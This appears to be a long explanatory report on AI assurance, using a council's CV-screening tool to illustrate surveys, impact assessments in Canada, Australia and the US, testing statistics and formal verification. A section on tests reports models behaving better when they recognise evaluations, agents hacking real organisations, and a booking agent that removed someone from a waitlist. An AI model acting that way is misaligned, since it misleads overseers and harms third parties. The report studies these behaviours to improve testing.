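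Larger surveys suggest that people do care about fairness. In a nationally representative poll published in late 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research institute, 91% said that AI systems must treat people fairly, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% in the same poll supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. These results are consistent with the focus groups, because people can want fair treatment without understanding how an auditor would measure it, and it is easy to agree with fairness when a pollster brings it up.

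Rules seem to reassure people too. Greenberg's *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents in which 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

Councils start with low public trust in their use of AI. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports on a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for Nesta, an innovation charity. Only 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41% thought that AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. An audit may not change the minds of that 41%, since participants in the focus groups who objected to a use of AI in principle found assurance about it less reassuring.

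### Why businesses buy so little outside assurance

*AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) surveyed 1,347 UK business leaders and managers in seven industries. Only 44% were comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with UK regulations. The most common reasons for discomfort were poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%) and of assurance techniques (50%). Almost all respondents (98%) had heard of risk assessment, but only 62% had heard of bias audits and 35% of red teaming.

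DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), which draws on this survey and an economic study, adds that most users of assurance want to reduce risks to their reputation. CDEI had warned in 2021 that this motive could lead to "ethics washing", in which companies choose the checks that make them look good. For example, a vendor afraid of headlines about sexism might pay for an audit of sex bias but not of disability bias.

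For its 2022 report, CDEI held roundtables, a symposium and interviews, and ran an online survey of 41 people in recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. Respondents in recruitment gave the highest priority to two barriers, a lack of skills and a lack of demand, though CDEI cautioned that it may have heard from fewer people in recruitment than in the other sectors. It also noted that recruitment has no dedicated regulator, whereas finance has the Financial Conduct Authority.

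Demand for independent assurance was still weak in 2026. Partnership on AI concluded that regulation, liability or market expectations drive companies to buy it. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt lists the organisation's explanations for low demand: unclear regulatory expectations, little awareness of what outside assurance offers, fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks of new systems.

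Pratt also describes a workshop that Partnership on AI co-hosted in Glasgow, where 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Asked which policies would help most, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, through registers of AI uses and incident reporting. Insurance was less popular. People who attend a workshop on AI assurance probably think that others should buy more of it, so this is weak evidence about buyers. Assurance providers also told DRCF that regulators could help drive demand, but they would profit from it.

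techUK is more optimistic, and wrote in June 2026 that demand is "real and growing". It was referring to safety-critical and highly regulated sectors such as defence, finance and health, so it may be right about those while Partnership on AI is right about the market as a whole. The council's vendor works in a sector where nobody in particular is asking.

### Whose needs go unmet

The table of roles in CDEI's December 2021 roadmap lists "N/A" for what affected individuals must demonstrate. That is reasonable, since nobody should have to prove that the tool that rejected them was trustworthy. But people with no part in producing assurance also have little influence over it. The vendor and the council choose the claim, set the criteria and receive the report, while the applicants may never learn that an audit took place.

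The timing of most assurance doesn't suit rejected applicants either, because they need evidence about what the tool did once it was in use. Assurance providers told Partnership on AI that they do most of their work before launch, and that monitoring after launch is the service customers request least.

One remedy is to consult affected people during an impact assessment. DSIT gives the example of an employer that wants software to infer emotions during job interviews. Applicants tell the employer that they wouldn't expect, or necessarily want, anyone to use their facial data this way. In response, the employer explains the system better and lets applicants opt out, but still uses it. Consultation improves the terms but doesn't give applicants a veto, and some may worry that opting out will count against them.

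Certificates would suit people who want a quick answer, but they could encourage misplaced trust. Many focus group participants were happy to rely on a certificate without knowing what the certifier had checked. They were least impressed by the idea of a product from a certified AI company, because they assumed the company would be checking itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, so the council's applicants might dismiss it or mistake it for proof that the tool is fair.

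Publishing results would let journalists and campaigners examine them on applicants' behalf. CDEI warned that applicants could adjust their CVs to score higher if a vendor revealed too much about how its tool works. It also warned that people might get reassuring but empty explanations if the vendor revealed too little. An applicant can learn from a public register that the council uses a screening tool, but not whether the tool misjudged them.

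Buyers could insist on more assurance. Partnership on AI's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* repeats the organisation's recommendation that governments build assurance requirements into procurement and funding. The council could make the vendor repeat its bias audit on real applicants each year and publish a summary in plain English. But a large vendor might refuse a small council, and the council's contract would not help people applying to private employers.

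Legislation could reach those employers. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) argues for the Ada Lovelace Institute that AI should be "safe before sale". But checks before sale would not be enough for applicants, and the institute's poll also found support for oversight during use. When an MP asked about guidance on AI in recruitment in November 2025, the minister pointed to DSIT's March 2024 guide, according to Parallel Parliament's *Recruitment* (2025). That guide encourages employers to ask their suppliers for a bias audit, but doesn't oblige them to show the audit to the people they reject.

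## Impact assessment and approval in government

Governments can demand more of their own departments than of private employers. Canada, Australia and the United States require government bodies to assess some AI systems for possible harm, normally before using them. The usual method is an impact assessment, which belongs to the risk family and has six steps.

The assessor first describes how the system will be used, in more detail than "a recruitment tool". For example, "the tool scores applications for clerical jobs, and recruiters read only the top fifth" shows that software alone rejects four in five applicants.

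Next, the assessor identifies who the system affects. For the council, these people include the applicants, the recruiters whose work changes, and people who never apply because they expect software to reject them.

The third step is to rate each possible harm for likelihood and severity. If a trial on old applications shows that the tool usually marks down people with long career breaks, the harm is likely. It may be moderate if an applicant misses out on one clerical job, but more severe if every council nearby uses the same tool.

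The assessor then chooses safeguards, such as having a recruiter read every application with a career break, and rates the harm again to estimate the residual risk. In the fifth step, somebody with the power to refuse weighs that risk against the benefits and signs the decision. This approval is a weaker check if that person has already promised councillors the savings.

The last step is a review after launch, when the council compares its predictions with who got interviews. The council should repeat the assessment if the vendor changes the model or if recruiters start using the tool for other jobs.

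Two international standards give guidance on this work. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) advises organisations to decide in advance when they will assess a system, who will approve the result and which uses need extra scrutiny. It also sets out what to record about the data, the model, the people affected and the foreseeable benefits and harms. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts general risk management to AI and starts from the organisation's objectives. Under it, the council might record the risk of a discrimination claim, while an impact assessor would record the applicant's lost job. Neither standard sets a pass mark. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work, requires impact assessments but does not prescribe a method.

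### Canada's scoring method

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a points-based online questionnaire, mandatory for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Some of the wording appears in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Departments must say, for example, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether they considered doing the job without automation, and how easily a decision could be reversed. The questions about harm cover its severity and duration but don't require a separate estimate of likelihood.

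The calculation works like this:

1. Add up the points for the risk questions. This gives the raw impact score, out of 169.
2. Add up the points for the mitigation questions. This gives the mitigation score, out of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise deduct nothing. The result is the current score.
4. Express the current score as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and 76% or more is Level IV (very high).

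Suppose a Canadian department bought the council's CV-screening system. Recruitment is one of the decision types in the questionnaire. The maximum scores below are real, but the example scores are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
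| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 96 |

A raw score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which would put the system at Level III. If the department also scores 62 out of 77 for mitigation, or 80.5%, it can deduct 15% from the raw score. That leaves 81.6, or 48% of the maximum, which lowers the system to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III.

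The deduction can lower a system by at most one level. It matters most for systems with a raw score between 76% and 88%, which it moves from Level IV to Level III.

Each level brings its own duties under Canada's directive on automated decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability, among other things. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed these duties:

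| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System can decide alone, but staff can override it | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
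| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | As Level I | Notice also points to a published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation published | Also reasons for each refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |

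A deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. Because the system in the example drops to Level II, an assistant deputy minister can approve it, and a human does not have to make the final decision.

The draft was stricter about low-impact systems than the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which required no specific approval at Levels I and II and no notice at Level I. A department can run even a system at the highest level, Level IV, if ministers approve it.

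Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and they publish the second set of results. They must also review the questionnaire on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### Australia and New South Wales

In June 2024, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*. It applies the country's AI ethics principles to government work, but each government writes its own binding rules.

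The second version of the federal Policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in December 2025. It requires agencies to assess any use of AI that meets at least one of several criteria, such as a material influence on administrative decisions or the potential for more than insignificant harm. Each of these uses has an accountable owner within the agency, and a board or senior executive oversees the high-risk ones.

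New South Wales has required its agencies to assess their own AI projects since 2022, under what is now the AI Assessment Framework. The project team rates the risks and safeguards. Higher-risk projects can go to an AI Review Committee, whose experts advise the agency, but the agency remains responsible for the decision. Both Australian schemes rely more on the assessor's judgement and less on a total score than Canada's does.

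### The US rules for high-impact AI

The US rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster but to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. The memorandum excludes national security systems and covers only the government's own use of AI, not its testing of frontier models.

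AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to the test quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that an agency must test such a system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff, build in fail-safes, provide appeals and let users give feedback.

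Agency heads can delegate the decision to accept a risk. An agency that cannot adequately reduce the risk must stop using the AI. However, its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, but the agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB, as *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains.

| Rules | What triggers an assessment | Who signs off | What can stop a deployment |
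|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A system makes or supports an administrative decision about a client | An assistant deputy minister, deputy head or the Treasury Board, depending on the level | Refusal of approval, or failure to publish the assessment |
| Australia (federal) | A use meets one of the policy's risk criteria | Officials within the agency, with senior oversight of high-risk uses | The agency's own decision |
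| New South Wales | An agency plans to use AI | The agency, with expert advice on higher-risk projects | The agency's own decision, after any advice |
| United States | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Officials chosen by the agency head | A risk the agency can't reduce, or a missing safeguard without a waiver |

Depending on the trigger, the same hiring tool may or may not need an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that Canada's rules apply to systems that make or support decisions. A hiring tool therefore still needs an assessment when a recruiter makes the final choice. The Treasury Board Secretariat has published an assessment for its own staffing pilot, Knockri, on Canada's Open Government Portal.

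In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review provides the justification for the decision, so the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. OPM's chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

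OPM's argument is reasonable if the review really is independent. But a recruiter who reads the tool's summary and recommendation may never look at the original CV. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, objected that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job and still escape the minimum safeguards. The ICO found that many British employers probably relied on solely automated decisions, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

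Staff shortages make an exemption that depends on careful reviews riskier, because agencies have fewer people to do them. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) attributes that description to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. The remark doesn't show that recruiters at the department skip their reviews.

### How US agencies handled the deadline

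Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared some of their answers with their public inventories of AI uses.

Some agencies had done a lot to comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact AI uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

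Other agencies were less convincing. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed it was still developing monitoring protocols and hadn't completed an independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security was using a high-impact app called Mobile Fortify, which lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

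Agencies could also avoid the requirements by reclassifying an AI use as not high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot uses at a national laboratory this way, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. These changes may have been correct, since office software is seldom a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. But each agency decided for itself whether it had to do the extra work.

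This may help explain why waivers were so rare, since an agency that can reclassify a system doesn't need one. M-25-21 allows a waiver if, for example, a safeguard would unacceptably impede critical operations. FedScoop described only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document search tool that the department didn't classify as high-impact.

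Waivers may become more important. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (October 2026) reported a new provision that lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI directive, even for prohibited uses. This weakens the department's rules, because one official can set aside both the safeguards and the bans.

### When departments mark their own work

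Critics worry that impact assessments can become mere paperwork, or that departments can adjust their answers to get the result they want. The US reclassifications don't prove deliberate manipulation, but NASA's case shows that an agency can describe its safeguards as complete when its own records show they are not.

Canada's scoring method leaves less room for vague answers, but it also creates poor incentives. A department that is one point short of the 80% threshold has a strong reason to reconsider an answer about mitigation. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer, so a department that knows less about a system's risks can get a lower risk score. If the department in the example knew so little about the vendor's data that it scored 18 for that area instead of 30, its raw score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the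 system would reach Level II without any credit for safeguards.

Adding up the points also allows mild answers in one area to offset severe ones in another. A system with the maximum impact score of 52 points, only 31% of the total, would be at Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. That is unlikely in practice, but it is odd that the questions about data carry slightly more weight overall than the questions about impact.

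Even honest departments may not know how good their safeguards have to be. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Canadian directive, told MPs that departments had looked for an acceptable standard to meet but that nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca. A department can therefore report that it has a process for testing bias without knowing whether that process is good enough.

Defenders of these schemes can point to publication, scoring and outside review. Publication helps. Reporters could spot the gap between NASA's statement and its inventory only because the inventory was public. Publication helps less when the answers are too general to check, or when nobody reads them.

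Scoring makes it easier to compare projects and to see why one needs more scrutiny than another. It also lets officials correct the method centrally. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the team in charge of the Canadian assessment calls it a work in progress and has revised the scoring over time. However, scores from different versions may not be comparable.

Outside review is probably the strongest reply, because a reviewer can challenge the answers in the assessment. Under the 2024 Canadian draft, experts would examine the completed assessment, its supporting documents and the system. Before launch, departments would also have to send the secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive. However, departments select their own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and a reviewer can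 be a contractor or another civil servant. A department may publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review.

Peer review is also required only from Level II, so a department's own answers determine whether an outsider has to check them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a system that helps staff prioritise benefit claims. Under an older version of the questionnaire, the system got a raw score of 30 and was rated Level I, which required neither peer review nor notice to claimants. That rating may well be right, but if the department had underestimated the risk, the process would not have required an outside expert to check its assessment. The secretariat could reduce this problem by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to outside reviewers.

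## Testing and formal verification

An impact assessment can identify the risk that a screening tool will overlook qualified people, but measuring how often it does so requires running the tool.

### From a test to a conclusion

Suppose the council's clerical jobs require a GCSE (a school exam) in English, and the tool rejects applicants when it doesn't find one on their CV. The council wants to know how often the tool misses one that is there.

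The tester first defines the intended use, which here is screening CVs for clerical jobs at this council, with the council's own settings. The tester then defines the measure, which is the share of CVs listing an English GCSE that the tool wrongly rejects. Measures with familiar names can be ambiguous. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives the example of "faithfulness", a common score for AI-written summaries, which can mean either that the source supports the summary or only that the source doesn't contradict it.

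The tester then needs a set of CVs with known answers. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises testers to match the test set to the product's purpose and to cover the different ways people will use it. The council could ask two recruiters to label past applications, and add some awkward CVs with two columns or scanned pages. The vendor must not have trained the tool on any of these CVs, or the tool may do better in the test than on new applicants.

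The council should set the pass mark before it sees any results. IMDA offers no universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. If 5,000 people with the GCSE apply each year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means about five wrongful rejections. The council might accept that if rejected applicants can ask for a review.

After running the test, the tester estimates the uncertainty and reports the limits. Instead of saying only that the tool passed, a good report would name the version, say that it missed no GCSEs in 3,000 CVs from last year's clerical applicants, and add that the test didn't cover handwritten CVs or other jobs.

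### Benchmarks, application tests, red teaming and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. It's useful for comparing models, but less so for judging a product built on one. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, gives the example that a general-purpose model might make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy.

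An application test examines the whole product in its intended setting. Testers usually start with the outputs, but a correct output can hide a fault. A chatbot may retrieve the wrong document, still give the right answer, and then fail on the next question. IMDA therefore recommends testing components too, either in isolation or by switching one off to see what changes.

Red teams, which can include AI models as well as people, can uncover problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, including ones that emerge only over a long conversation. But their results don't show how often the system fails in normal use, because the attackers choose their inputs. If a red team gets a poor CV shortlisted by a council's AI system on its fortieth attempt, the council learns that the trick works but can't conclude that one in 40 applicants will succeed with it.

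Monitoring checks the system once it is in use, so it can catch changes in the applicants or the software. It is limited because the right answer is often unknown. The council sees how well the people it hires perform, but never learns how the people it rejected would have done. It can still count how often recruiters overrule the tool, and have someone read a random sample of rejected CVs.

### How many tests are enough

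If the tool's true failure rate is *p*, it passes all of *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
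|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The council needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support its pass mark. A tool with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass them all about 5% of the time, and a worse tool would do so less often. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester would then need about 4,700 tests in total.

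IMDA's guide suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults, but a tool that passes 50 tests could still fail about one time in 17. The guide also wrongly states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing even one failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

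The bound also assumes that the tester reports every test. If a vendor whose system fails on 1 in 1,000 CVs ran ten separate tests of 3,000 CVs each, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one test with no failures, and could report only that result.

### When 3,000 tests count for less

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. A tester who runs 30 CVs through the tool 100 times each has 3,000 results, but if the tool always gives the same result for the same CV, those results contain no more information than 30 tests. The upper bound is then about 10%, not 0.1%.

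Groups of similar tests cause a milder version of this problem. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within groups of four closely related questions for the 12 best models tested. At those values, 3,000 tests in groups of four are worth roughly 1,900 to 2,400 independent ones.

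Kelly and colleagues mainly studied consistency. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 86%.

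That is a large drop, though smaller than it would be if errors were spread at random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few errors, so a tester who had written only those three would have missed the problem.

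Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these scores don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right. But the results show why the council shouldn't treat one successful run on each CV as proof of consistency.

The 3/*n* bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose the tool fails on 1 in 1,000 clerical CVs but 1 in 100 social work CVs. If the council starts using it for both, and social workers make up a fifth of applicants, the overall failure rate rises to 2.8 in 1,000.

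Even an update meant as an improvement can invalidate an earlier test result. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes a Singaporean test of a voice chatbot for training medical students, in which fixing one issue sometimes caused new problems elsewhere. Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. When Kelly and colleagues increased how much Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned before answering, its consistency score rose from 35% to 68%.

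Retesting helps, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires it every quarter. But if the vendor sees which CVs the tool failed on and corrects those cases, a second run on the same CVs will make the tool look better than it is. The tester needs to keep some CVs secret or collect new ones.

### AI models as graders

Judging 3,000 written summaries of CVs takes much longer than checking 3,000 GCSEs, where each answer is right or wrong, so testers often use another AI model to grade the summaries. IMDA warns that such graders can be inconsistent between runs and may score longer answers higher. It says they should supplement expert judgement, not replace it.

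Human graders are imperfect too. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images against reference explanations, and any two of them gave the same score only 58% of the time on average. The AI grader agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with one another. That suggests it could stand in for a fifth person on that task, but both the people and the AI might be unreliable.

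Kelly and colleagues graded answers with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a model from another company, Claude Fable 5.2, check the ones Gemini had marked wrong. Claude flagged only 3% of these as possibly right, which suggests that Gemini rarely failed correct answers. The check didn't cover wrong answers that Gemini had passed. For assurance, those errors are more dangerous because someone may rely on a passing result.

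If a grader catches only 80% of real failures, 3,000 tests with no reported failures are only as good as 2,400 tests with a perfect grader, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. Testers can estimate the share of failures a grader catches by planting known failures among the answers and counting how many it finds. If people recheck only the answers that the grader marked wrong, they won't find the failures it missed.

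### Systems that behave differently in a test

Testers normally assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. AI models can sometimes recognise tests even though nobody designed them to.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell test transcripts from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, could tell a random test from a random real conversation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

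There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested whether models would secretly break rules. The models did so less often when they were more aware of being tested. A good test result may therefore understate how often a model would break rules in real use.

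Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) lists Anthropic among several companies whose agents hacked other organisations. According to Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

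A tool that only extracts exam results from CVs is unlikely to behave differently in a test. The risk would be greater if the vendor built an LLM agent that could also email applicants and change their records. The council's tester should then avoid obvious clues that it is a test, such as applicants called "Test Person 1", and compare the test results with logs from normal use. More tests wouldn't solve this problem, because they could all share the same clue.

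### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how testing works on real products. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other places, including the UK, the US and Germany.

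| Tester | Organisation | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Advai | Checkmate | Scam and fact checker |
| AIDX | Fourtitude | Customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities |
| AIDX | Synapxe | Health information assistant |
| AIDX and Aiquris | ultra mAInds | Search tool for company documents |
| Fairly | MIND Interview | Candidate-screening tool |
| Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Changi Airport | Chatbot for passengers |
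| Knovel | HTX | Productivity assistant |
| LatticeFlow | Unnamed financial institution | Investment insights for client managers |
| Parasoft | NCS | Coding assistant |
| PwC | Standard Chartered | Email writer for client managers |
| PwC | UOB | Internal question-and-answer chatbot |
| QuantPi | Unique | Investment research assistant |
| Resaro | MSD | Confidential |
| Resaro | Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant |
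| Softserve | Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports |
| Verify AI | Unnamed insurer | Road safety chatbot |
| Vulcan | Unnamed manufacturer | Multilingual knowledge chatbot |

The organisers allowed only tests that outsiders ran on actual applications, not checks of underlying models or paperwork. The candidate-screening tool is the closest to the council's. Its tester measured bias by comparing selection rates across sexes, races and combinations of the two.

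Softserve, which tested the hospital's system, showed the value of examining an application's intermediate steps. The system reads patients' medical reports, extracts key facts and recommends follow-up checks. Softserve first compared the final output with an expert's answer. It then added a test of the extracted facts, and another that ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether the recommendation followed. Without these tests, a summary that left out the number of polyps might still have scored well overall.

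At Changi Airport, PRISM Eval made thousands of attempts to get harmful content out of the chatbot, while Guardrails AI simulated many kinds of passenger. The testers also measured how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the safety tests but be useless to passengers.

The most common difficulty was finding or making suitable test data, which affected 13 of the 17 cases. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security rules restricted what testers could see, and in another five, testers had trouble connecting to the application. In four cases, testers couldn't follow what happened inside the application. In three cases, testers struggled to reproduce results because the application gave different answers to the same input.

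Choosing what to test took up much of the time, and most testers ran only a few hundred cases. Even 300 cases without a failure would leave an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, which may be acceptable for an internal search tool but not for medical advice. Two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, so larger tests were possible for some applications.

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation didn't ask for the test results, and the foundation published the methods and lessons instead. This probably made companies more willing to take part. The pilot is evidence about how to test AI products, but without the results it's hard to tell how good or safe these applications were.

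### From the pilot to accredited testers

The organisers followed the pilot with a permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. It finds testers for companies with AI applications and may pay some of the cost. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results remain confidential and regulators aren't expected to offer participants regulatory certainty. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The latest group included a hiring agent from impress.ai, tested by Asenion, and a job-matching tool from Jobstreet, tested by AIDX.

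IMDA published its testing guide in January 2026, drawing on the pilot, and added a separate kit for AI agents that October. The kit covers both an agent's result and how the agent reaches it. Chee describes an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class, but found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only for a booking might have passed the agent.

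In October the foundation also accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a firm's competence to test for a defined set of risks. Accreditation doesn't guarantee that an AI system is safe, and the tests don't cover later updates to the system.

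### Standards for testing methods

International standards could make it easier to compare reports from different testers. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise benchmark testing and red teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. It would join ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which applies software-testing standards to AI.

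The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), which covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The council needs the second kind, because it already knows the outcomes for last year's applicants and would use the model on new ones.

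### What formal verification proves

However many CVs the tester tries, the tool might fail on the next one. Formal verification avoids this by proving that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Imagine a tiny neural network that scores applicants from *x*, their years of experience (0 to 40), and *q*, their number of qualifications (0 to 5). It has two internal units:

- *a* = max(0, *x* + 2*q* − 4)
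- *b* = max(0, *x* + *q* − 6)

The score is 50 + 3*a* − 4*b*. The vendor wants to prove that a higher *q* never lowers the score. This isn't obvious, because *b* grows with *q* and lowers the applicant's score.

Each unit is either off, with a value of zero, or on. That gives four cases, and within each one the score changes at a constant rate:

| Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Effect on the score of raising *q* by 1 | Can this happen? |
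|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | Yes |
| On | Off | +6 | Yes |
| On | On | +2 | Yes |
| Off | On | −4 | No |

The last case would break the rule, so the vendor has to show that it can't occur. In that case *b* is on, which requires *x* + *q* to be more than 6, and *a* is off, which requires *x* + 2*q* to be at most 4. Since *q* is never negative, *x* + *q* can't be larger than *x* + 2*q*, so the two conditions can't both hold. The score has no sudden jumps between cases, so the property holds for every applicant in the range.

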